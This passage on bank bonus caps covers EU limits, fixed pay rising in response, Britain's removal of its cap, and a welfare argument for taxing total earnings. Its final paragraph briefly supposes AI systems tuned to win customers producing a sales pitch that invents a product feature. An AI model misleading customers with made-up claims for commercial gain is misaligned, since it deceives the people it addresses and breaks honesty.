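Since 2014 the EU has limited bankers' bonuses to the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders agree. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation regulation in banking*, found that banks made up for the limit by raising executives' fixed pay. They found no reduction in risk-taking, but call this evidence only suggestive.

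The model predicts that a cap will raise fixed pay, whether or not it improves how people divide their effort. Some of the increase also came from "role-based allowances", which several banks classed as fixed pay but could later change or withdraw. The European Banking Authority objected to most of these allowances in 2014.

After Britain removed its limit in 2023, De Angelis and colleagues found that top bankers' fixed pay fell while their bonuses and total pay rose. Lifting the cap in the example likewise cuts a talented worker's salary from 78,000 to 48,000 dollars and roughly doubles her bonus. British banks' return on equity fell, but this does not by itself show that the stronger bonuses did harm, because higher pay costs would reduce it even if everyone worked as before. To judge the limit or its removal, a researcher would need to know whether bankers managed long-term risks more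 carefully under the limit, and how much their employers spent on other ways to attract them.

If banks can relabel bonuses as fixed pay, a regulator can limit only total earnings. Bénabou and Tirole found that such a limit works or fails for much the same reasons as a bonus cap. A small tax on total earnings is safer, and in their model it always raises welfare. It narrows the difference in take-home pay between talented and less talented workers on the same contract, so firms can offer smaller bonuses and still get the two groups to choose different contracts. The tax also weakens bonuses that were already efficient, but weakening them slightly reduces welfare by almost nothing.

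A similar cap on tuning AI systems would be much harder to enforce. A pay contract states the bonus rate, but no comparable document records how strongly a firm has tuned a model to win customers. Regulators could more easily penalise the results, such as a sales pitch that invents a silicone watch case.
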